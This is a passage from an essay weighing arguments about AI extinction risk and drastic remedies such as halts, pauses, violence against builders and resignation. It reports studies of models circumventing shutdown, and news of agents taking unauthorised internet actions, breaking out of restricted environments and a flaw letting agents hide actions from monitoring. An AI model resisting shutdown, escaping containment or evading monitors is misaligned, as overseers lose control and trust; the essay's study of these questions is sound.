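The best objection to all this is that most people can't examine an orbit or an AI system themselves, so they depend on what others tell them, and money affects who investigates a danger, who speaks about it and who exaggerates. *The Bottom Line* allows that the bidding could be evidence about what the boxes contain. Owners who think there is a good case for their box may be more willing to hire an advertiser, or owners who fear that theirs is empty may bid more.

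Suppose a mayor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the river will flood his town, and an engineer warns him that it will. If a flood were coming, she would warn him nine times out of ten. If no flood were coming and she had nothing to gain, she would give a false warning only one time in ten. Her warning should therefore raise his estimate to 50 per cent. He then learns that her firm would build the flood wall. If that means she would warn him half the time even when the town was safe, his estimate should be only about 17 per cent.

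The objection is partly right, because a warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weak evidence of danger. Learning about the contract gives the mayor good reason to lower his estimate from 50 per cent to 17. But the warning isn't evidence of safety, so he shouldn't go below the 10 per cent he started with, unless the engineer is more likely to warn him when no flood is coming than when one is.

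It also matters how much the engineer would gain, which may have little to do with how much the wall would cost the town. A cheap remedy with only one supplier can give that supplier a strong motive to exaggerate the danger. A worldwide halt to AI would be extremely expensive, but no contractor would be paid for it. The people who call for it may still gain donations or prestige.

The people who would have to pay for a remedy have their own motive to play down the danger. If a thorough safety test might force a company to scrap its best product, the company may test less thoroughly or publish less of what it finds. The public would then see little evidence of danger even if the danger were great. So the more expensive the remedy is, the less weight we should give to reassurances from those who would pay for it.

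These motives are hard to weigh in the case of AI. A halt would badly damage Anthropic, so its head of alignment seems to have no obvious motive for agreeing that AI could well kill everyone. But a company may benefit if people think its product is extraordinarily powerful. An outsider who can't tell which motive is stronger will do better to look at the evidence, as far as they can follow it.

### A criticism that doesn't depend on the remedy

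Critics can attack the case for AI danger without mentioning what a halt would cost. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges one of the main premises of that case in this way. When people first hear that AI might get out of control, they often reply that we could switch it off. The usual answer is that a capable system might resist. Thorstad asks what supports this answer in the cases that matter, where the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction and people have asked it to shut down.

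One argument is that a system can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on, so almost any system will try to stay on. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, and that respecting people's wishes may be one of them. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals it might have. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the system's goals are and how it weighs them.

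Another argument comes from experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Its figure fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

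Thorstad accepts that this shows some resistance in some situations. But he notes that it was one study of one task, that no one would have come to harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad thinks these results are far from showing that a system would ignore a clear and urgent request while it was causing a catastrophe.

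He also examines two mathematical results. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone pressing it. Thorstad compares this agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down changes the situation, because the agent learns from it what people want and that something may have gone wrong. In the other result, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training, however strangely those rewards would make it behave in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

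All of this shows at most that the premise needs better support. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that shutting down a dangerous system would be easy. His comparison with the dog also works only if the system cares what people want, and many who fear AI doubt that it will. Thorstad replies that they need to state and defend the assumption that it won't. They could defend it with evidence, for example by finding systems that resist shutdown when the request is clear and the stakes are high.

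Thorstad discusses the drawbacks of a remedy only after he has dealt with these arguments. Cullen and colleagues try to prevent resistance to shutdown by training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple game where agents collect coins, an agent trained this way will often let the game end early, even if it could have collected far more coins by continuing. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and says we should find out how serious the shutdown problem is before deciding whether to accept it. He does not argue that the problem must be small because the tax is high, and his objections to the experiments and the theorems would be just as strong if there were no tax.

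## The case for accepting the danger but rejecting the drastic measure

A patient can believe her doctor about the tumour and still refuse the operation. She may think that the surgeon couldn't reach the tumour, that the operation would kill her sooner than the disease would, or that it would require a kidney taken without the donor's consent. She may be right about any of these, but none of them makes the tumour smaller.

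People who take this view think the danger may well be real, and they blame the unacceptable conclusion on the bridging premise, which links the danger to the drastic measure. That premise can be false for one measure and true for another. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can condemn violence, doubt that a worldwide ban would work, support a short pause and be unsure whether to leave her job.

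### Violence by individuals

The charge that sincere believers in the danger would turn to violence concerns only their sincerity. But a critic can also use the same thought to argue about the danger itself:

1. If AI is likely to kill everyone, it would be right to use violence against the people building it.
2. It would not be right.
3. So AI is not likely to kill everyone.

The argument is valid, and the leading campaigners against AI accept line 2. They reject line 1.

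The argument resurfaced in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire on an outside gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to court documents that Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) describe in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, he was carrying a text about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and show that he was sincere. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum he had joined, said he had no role in the group and condemned the violence. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, condemned it too.

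Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, quotes him alongside Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who said the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. Lehane's claim is about causes and might be true. A frightening book can push an unstable reader towards violence whether or not the book is right, just as an accurate report of a murder can provoke a revenge killing. Krishnan's word "logical" suggests he meant the stronger claim in line 1. If so, he agrees with the attacker about what belief in the danger requires.

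Wright thinks it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, though he doesn't hold people morally responsible for crimes they never meant to encourage. He suggests that another cause is the impression that powerful people are denying Yudkowsky's arguments a fair hearing, and he points to the $50 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given to a political fund that fights AI regulation. He sees no reason to blame the arguments more than that impression. Wright admits that this is speculation about one man's mind, but the opposite theory is speculation too.

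Yudkowsky's main reply to line 1 is that violence could not prevent the catastrophe. If one AI company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it had wanted and hire its researchers. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built anywhere to kill people everywhere, so he thinks stopping one builder would save nobody, whereas stopping a coal-fired power station at least keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. He also argues that a terrible act need not achieve anything, though a desperate person may feel that it must, and gives the example of a parent who could kill a hundred puppies without curing their child's cancer.

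Violence would probably also backfire. It would help opponents discredit everyone who worries about AI, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make international cooperation harder. Evidence from other movements supports this, though less firmly than campaigners sometimes suggest. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, but they studied struggles for independence or a change of regime, which differ greatly from a campaign for a treaty. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Nonviolent protest made readers more favourable to the cause, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. So a movement that uses violence seems to give up support that peaceful protest would have won.

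Many people find these replies chilling. Someone who says only that murder would be ineffective seems to leave open whether he would approve of it if it worked. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* calls the violence "morally wrong", and most readers would want to hear that before any argument about effectiveness.

The practical reply is enough to defeat the backward inference, because line 1 is false if violence wouldn't help. But it is a much weaker guide to conduct. It makes restraint depend on a forecast, and someone contemplating murder may trust his own forecast more than Yudkowsky's. If murder is wrong whatever the stakes, line 1 is false even if murder would help.

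Philosophers disagree about whether any act is wrong whatever the stakes. Some think we may break even a grave prohibition to avert a large enough disaster, such as human extinction. When people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he denied having said that it would be and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that people easily persuade themselves that something terrible would serve the greater good, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their own reasoning. Someone who judges acts only by their expected outcomes could answer that even a tiny chance of saving everyone is worth a great deal. But they would also have to count the chance that their violence brings the catastrophe closer, for instance by wrecking support for a treaty, and they have no good reason to think this chance is smaller.

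### Enforcement by states

Yudkowsky would have states destroy a data centre that defied a ban, and critics ask how he can defend that and condemn the attack on Altman's home. He answers that lawful force, when it works as it should, is predictable and avoidable. A citizen who learns the rules and pays her taxes can expect the police not to shoot her, but she has no way to learn the rules of an unknown number of angry strangers. Under his proposal, a government could avoid an airstrike by not building an illegal data centre.

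Predictability matters a great deal to people who live under laws, even bad ones, but it isn't enough to make force legitimate, since a gangster who collects the same sum from every shop on the first of the month is also predictable. MIRI's draft treaty would allow force not only against states that signed it, which have at least agreed to its terms, but also against states that refused. Its defenders must therefore also argue that people may protect themselves from a project that endangers them even if the builder never accepted the rule. The strength of this argument depends on how large, close and certain the danger is.

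People who accept the danger but reject the drastic measure usually cite arms control as a precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from arming itself. Treaties, inspections and export controls slowed the spread without one, and most people have never dealt with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections.

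The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent for an AI ban. Governments negotiated it after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, whereas AI has not yet caused comparable destruction. The treaty also let five states keep the weapons they already had, while an AI ban would require the leading states to give up something they expect to make them rich. AI companies have millions of customers, and hydrogen bombs never had a commercial market. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are easier to monitor than germs, because few factories can make them and a large cluster needs a great deal of power. A better training algorithm would be harder to control, since one person can carry it across a border.

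These comparisons help to test the claim that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. It probably wouldn't at first, because the draft treaty's limit of sixteen advanced chips would affect hardly anyone except companies, governments and a few wealthy enthusiasts. But the claim becomes more plausible the longer the ban lasts. If researchers kept finding ways to train powerful AI with less computing power, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually perhaps the ones in people's homes. The draft's supporters would restrict research to prevent this, but that would also threaten freedom. So a person might reasonably accept a ten-year ban and reject a permanent one.

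Some critics are sure that a ban must end in tyranny but are oddly unworried about AI itself. They don't think governments could inspect data centres without becoming tyrannical, yet they expect companies to control machines more intelligent than any government. Both are forecasts about things nobody has tried. If the critics are right about the ban, we may have to make a horrible choice between tyranny and a serious risk of extinction, because there is no guarantee of a better option.

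### A pause

Some people who take the danger seriously reject even a pause, which is much milder than an airstrike. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

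His first two reasons count against the bridging premise, while the third is partly about the danger itself. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

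Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to avoid catastrophe but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland proposes that America pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then would go as slowly as it could without losing.

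Amodei and Lifland can each reject the other's plan and still think AI is dangerous, because their disagreement depends largely on how far America is ahead of China and how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If making AI safe takes six extra months, America could perhaps do it alone and keep its lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

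The objection from rivals also depends on what the rivals believe. Suppose America and China can each race or halt. If both governments think the winner will safely rule the world, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and a promise to halt is worth little without enforcement. If both think the winner will die along with everyone else, neither gains by racing while the other halts, and each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists uses of AI that Amodei himself fears, including swarms of armed drones and a global totalitarian dictatorship. These dangers give democracies a reason not to lose a race, but also give everyone a reason to prefer an agreement they can check.

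Pausing AI development would delay its benefits, and that loss matters even if the danger is real. Suppose a year's pause would delay medicines that would have saved ten million lives. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, that is as bad as raising the chance of extinction by one-eighth of a percentage point, so the pause would have to lower that chance by more than this to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent can therefore oppose the pause if he thinks it would bring the figure no lower than about 9.9 per cent. But he would have to explain why an extra year of safety research would achieve so little. Amodei could hardly argue that, given how much he thinks careful work achieves, and he does want the industry to slow down.

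### Ought implies can

Infeasibility seems to be a more decisive objection to halting AI than expense. If we accept for the sake of argument that "ought implies can" has no exceptions, we have no duty to halt AI unless we can.

A man who can't swim sees a child drowning far from the shore. He has no duty to swim out to her, but she is still drowning. It would be absurd for him to reason that if she were drowning he ought to swim to her, that he can't, and that she must therefore be all right. His mistake is in the first step, which holds only for people who can swim. He does have other duties, such as shouting for help or looking for a boat. Similarly, people who can't halt AI may still have a duty to slow it down, make it safer or prepare for an accident.

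Whether a drastic measure is possible also depends on who is acting. No company can halt AI development everywhere, and neither can most governments, but they might be able to do it together. Ten passers-by may be able to lift a car off a cyclist even though none of them could lift it alone. Each can truthfully say "I can't lift this car", but that would be a poor excuse for all ten to walk away. Each ought at least to take hold of the car, or say that he will if the others do. Similarly, a company can't stop the industry if its rivals refuse to stop, but it can stop its own work, and it can promise to stop if the others will.

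People sometimes say "can't" when they mean "won't". If America and China each refused to discuss a halt because the other would never agree, each would help make its own excuse true. The principle that "ought" implies "can" excuses people from what they are unable to do, and it would be strange if being unwilling to do something also excused them.

### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which is a little evidence of what AI companies can do. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow work on the most advanced AI, or stop it for a while. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post that quotes the passage, notes that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in.

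By the start of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They did so after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

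OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after only 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

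OpenAI described all this publicly on 23 October. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had said that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

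On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had again delayed its work, putting off its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He says no safety incident prompted this delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure, and reports that Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it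 isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Delaying one stage of training slows progress much less than a halt would, because research continues. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

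*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on the announcement, questions whether outsiders can verify the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue, and it kept releasing products in the meantime.

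So companies can stop part of their work for a few weeks while their rivals carry on. This is poor evidence that the whole world could stop for decades, since the two companies each chose what to stop and when to start again, and neither had to trust the other. But it undermines the argument that the danger can't be real because the only possible response is a worldwide halt, since two of the companies that would have to be persuaded to join such a halt tried smaller responses.

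### Leaving a career

Resignation is a measure one person can take alone. Jacob Coxon and Anthropic's head of alignment both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left the company and the head of alignment stayed, so believing in the danger evidently doesn't settle whether to resign.

The most common reason for staying is that someone else would take the job. Suppose an engineer does 100 units of work a year and her replacement would do 90. If she leaves, the company loses 10 units a year, plus any work lost while it looks for a replacement. Yudkowsky accepts that other researchers would replace those who quit, whether or not that excuses the ones who stay.

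The argument is weaker for people with rare skills, and weaker still if many people leave together, because the company will run out of good replacements. It also creates a problem for people who stay to make AI safer, because someone else might do a safety researcher's job almost as well too. To justify staying, she needs to think that she is much better or more careful than her likely successor, while the engineer needs to think that he isn't. Someone who works on both capability and safety may end up making both claims.

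Amodei had to decide whether to work in the field at all, which he calls a "haunting question". He decided that a careful company could improve the whole industry, in what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. His approach helps only if the improvement in practices outweighs the harm from that acceleration, and outsiders have little evidence that it does except the word of Amodei, who has spent years building the company.

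The arguments from replaceability and influence don't address the objection of someone who doesn't want to take part in something wrong. In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job in a laboratory that researches it. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. If only results count, George should take the job. Williams thinks it also matters that George would be spending his life on a project he abhors.

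An engineer who sees advanced AI as George sees nerve gas has a reason to resign even if her departure changes nothing. The reason is stronger if she makes models more capable than if she protects them from thieves, because she is then more involved in making them dangerous. In either case, she has this reason only if she thinks the danger is real, so it would be odd to treat her reluctance to resign as evidence that the danger isn't real.

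An engineer with a mortgage can accept that AI is dangerous without quitting immediately. She could move to other work in the same company, save for a year and then leave, or stay and support regulation. She could also conclude that she ought to leave and is failing to do so. That is unpleasant to admit, and she may be tempted to decide instead that AI must be safe because she can't quit, but the admission is more honest.

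### Whether safety work makes things worse

Many people who stay at AI companies hope to make the technology safer. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that this may be a mistake *because* AI is dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk. You are certain she will fall sooner or later. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. The chalk will help her climb higher, where a fall may kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her.

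Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

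It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues tell readers who find this repugnant to decide which premise to give up. That is a proper way to reason backward from a conclusion, because it leaves open which premise is false.

Optimists reject premise 1 because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The authors give three replies. First, every safety measure relies somewhere on fallible people or devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Third, even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

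Other critics would limit the damage that a failing system can do. The authors accept ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral when we know a virus is coming, but they doubt that such measures would help much against a final catastrophe. They also point out that these measures might make the date of the first failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows faster the longer the failure is delayed. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after one year or after nine, the average wait is still five years, but the average damage is (1 + 81) / 2, or 41 units.

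A further objection is that later failures matter too. *AI Safety* gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, his first successful attack will be on the town and will kill far more people, but you should obviously still save the village. *AI Safety* accepts this, but replies that we can't be as sure of a final AI catastrophe, and that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one. Making AI seem safe might also attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward.

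Premise 3 is plausible for some safety work and doubtful for the rest. A technique that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue may pay for the next, more powerful model. It is harder to see how better security for the model's weights would have that effect. The paper exempts sterilised surgical instruments from its argument because sterilising a scalpel doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous one.

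Premise 1 assumes a lot, because chalk may save a climber who has some chance of reaching the top. It also assumes that she keeps climbing. One reply the authors leave for others to explore is that people might choose not to develop extremely powerful AI. Halting development would be like persuading the climber to come down while she is still four feet up. So someone who accepts their argument may have a reason to stop making AI safer, but also has a stronger reason than before to want developers to stop building it.

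## The case for demanding stronger evidence before drastic action

A headteacher who notices a faint smell of gas will open a window at once, but she will want better evidence before sending nine hundred children home. A leak is equally likely whichever action she is considering, but she wants more evidence before evacuating because doing so needlessly would cause more harm than opening a window.

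Some people agree that the drawbacks of halting AI development don't make a catastrophe less likely, and they may not object to a halt in principle. But they think such a drastic measure needs strong evidence, and that nobody has produced it.

### How sure we need to be

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be very sure before we accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison. We can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a defective buckle would probably do little harm.

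The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the idea to research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. In tests on rats, a false positive makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry pays for unnecessary regulation. A false negative makes it look safer than it is, and people may get cancer. In any one experiment, researchers can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. They could reduce both by using more rats, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

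Researchers take inductive risks even when they look down a microscope. Three groups of experts examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. The third group, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry, settled their disagreements by majority vote. Douglas argues that pathologists should consider the foreseeable consequences of misjudging a borderline slide.

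Our values help to decide how much evidence we should ask for, but they aren't evidence themselves. Douglas says that "I want X to be true" is still a bad argument for X. So inductive risk doesn't support backward inference. Deciding to keep the children at their desks doesn't give the headteacher any evidence that the pipes are sound.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses. We might be sure enough that a batch of polio vaccine is safe to give it to monkeys, but not sure enough to give it to children, so no single verdict suits both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both the same probability and let each decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this proposal, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that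 the probability is 90 per cent, and must have judged the evidence good enough for that. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced great difficulties. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, sides with Rudner about scientists who advise governments, and argues that in practice they can't avoid value judgements.

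Jeffrey's advice is good for people who estimate the danger of AI, even if nobody can follow it perfectly. A forecaster who lowers her estimate because she fears a halt misleads everyone who uses the estimate for another purpose, such as deciding whether to pay for better security. A 3 per cent chance of catastrophe might justify inspecting AI companies but not shutting them down.

### Whether high stakes can take away knowledge

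Some philosophers make a stronger claim, known as *pragmatic encroachment*, that the stakes can affect whether a person knows something, even if their evidence stays the same.

Their standard example comes from Keith DeRose. A man and his wife drive to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay, and find a long queue. He suggests going home, saying he knows the bank will be open tomorrow because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, the couple have written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless their pay is in the account by Monday. When his wife asks whether he knows the bank will be open, he says he doesn't, and that he had better go in and make sure. His answer sounds right in both versions.

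Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue for the view without relying on our reactions to this story. Their argument has three premises:

1. We can know something without being certain of it.
2. If you know that an option will turn out best, you are justified in taking it.
3. If enough is at stake, a small chance of being wrong can mean that you aren't justified in taking it.

Suppose the man in the second version knows that the bank will be open. Then he knows that going home will turn out best, so by premise 2 he is justified in going home. But by premise 3 he isn't justified, so he doesn't know that the bank will be open, even though the same evidence was enough for him to know it when less depended on it.

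The main objection is that, on this view, two people could have the same evidence and only one of them would know. A woman who has checked the opening hours carefully might not know them, while a man who has barely glanced at them does, because she has more to lose. *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides* (2015) describes two further problems: we seem to gain and lose knowledge as our interests change, and it is hard to say whose interests count. The second problem would be severe in the case of AI, since a shareholder in a chip company and a patient waiting for a new drug have different things at stake. A critic can avoid these problems by rejecting premise 2 and saying that someone with a lot to lose can know the bank will be open but ought to check anyway.

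Experiments haven't settled whether ordinary people think stakes affect knowledge. Moruzzi, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, put versions of the bank story to 4,504 people in fifteen countries and found that the stakes made no difference to whether people said the character knew. Romero, Singh and colleagues, in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, observe that studies that hold the evidence fixed rarely find an effect, while studies that ask how much evidence someone would need consistently find one. *The Stakes Effect*, a later paper, calls the data "inconclusive at best".

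Jason Stanley goes further than Fantl and McGrath. He thinks that when rising stakes cause a person to lose knowledge, they also lose some of their evidence, which changes even the probabilities for them. Fantl and McGrath find this implausible, because offering somebody a huge bet on a die doesn't change the probability that it will land on six. They seem right. But even if Stanley were right, his view would do little to help people who reason backwards about AI. Losing some of the evidence of danger wouldn't give them evidence of safety, and high stakes could take away a minister's knowledge that AI is safe as well as a campaigner's knowledge that it is dangerous.

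### The threshold

We can calculate how likely a catastrophe must be before a measure is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *r* be the share of the risk the measure would remove, and *C* the cost of the measure, including any new harm it does.

If we do nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. If we take the measure, we pay *C* for certain and still face the rest of the risk, so the expected loss is *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The measure is worth taking if this second figure is smaller than the first, which is true when

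p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p* = C / (r × L).

Suppose a worldwide halt would cause a loss of 10 units, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and the halt would reduce the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. The halt lowers the average loss only if that probability would otherwise be above the threshold of 10 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 5 per cent. The table gives the average loss in each case.

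| | A catastrophe would happen without a halt | No catastrophe would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 810 | 10 |
| No halt | 1,000 | 0 |

The 810 is the 10 units lost by halting plus an expected loss of 800, because the catastrophe would still happen four times out of five. The table contains the same two kinds of mistake as the dioxin studies. Halting when there is no danger wastes 10 units, while failing to halt when there is danger loses 190 more than necessary, which is nineteen times as bad. So a halt breaks even when a false alarm is nineteen times as likely as a real danger, which again means a 5 per cent probability of danger.

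If the halt would remove only a fiftieth of the risk (*r* = 0.02), perhaps because some countries would cheat, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If it would remove less than a hundredth, it wouldn't be justified even if the catastrophe were certain. And if it would make a catastrophe more likely, *r* would be negative and no probability could justify it.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe, *p*, at 10 per cent should therefore support the first halt and oppose the second, even though *p* is the same in both cases. Her doubts about inspections, or about whether a pause is feasible, are doubts about *r*, so they raise the threshold without making AI any safer.

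The formula can't account for an act being wrong regardless of what it achieves, and people disagree about how to compare the harm of extinction with the harm of delayed medicines.

### When asking for more evidence is a mistake

People who demand more evidence because of the losses a halt would cause must also accept that a larger catastrophe is a reason to demand less. If the catastrophe in the example caused a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

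In one of Rudner's examples, physicists on the Manhattan Project had to accept the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they tested it. Rudner wondered how high a probability they had insisted on, and whether they had thought in those terms at all. In this case, the claim that needed very strong evidence was that the test was *safe*. By the same reasoning, a company about to train a far more capable AI system should be very sure that the system won't escape the company's control.

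Asking for stronger evidence also usually means waiting for it, so it matters whether the evidence will arrive in time. Suppose that after a year of research we would know for certain whether a catastrophe is coming. Waiting that year would let us avoid an unnecessary halt, but it might then be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

With the figures in the table and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, halting now has an expected loss of 10 + (0.06 × 800), or 58. Waiting for the research would have an expected loss of 0.06 × 810, or 48.6, if we could be sure of still having time to act afterwards. Waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above about 82 per cent. But if the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, halting now has an expected loss of 250, and waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 12 per cent.

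So asking for more evidence is most reasonable when our estimate of the risk is close to the threshold for drastic action. The evidence also has to be something that somebody could produce. Someone who says they will believe in the danger only after an AI system has killed a million people is asking for evidence that will come too late for many of the people they might have saved.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of extinction

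The formula is useful only if we have some idea of *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that we don't. They think governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

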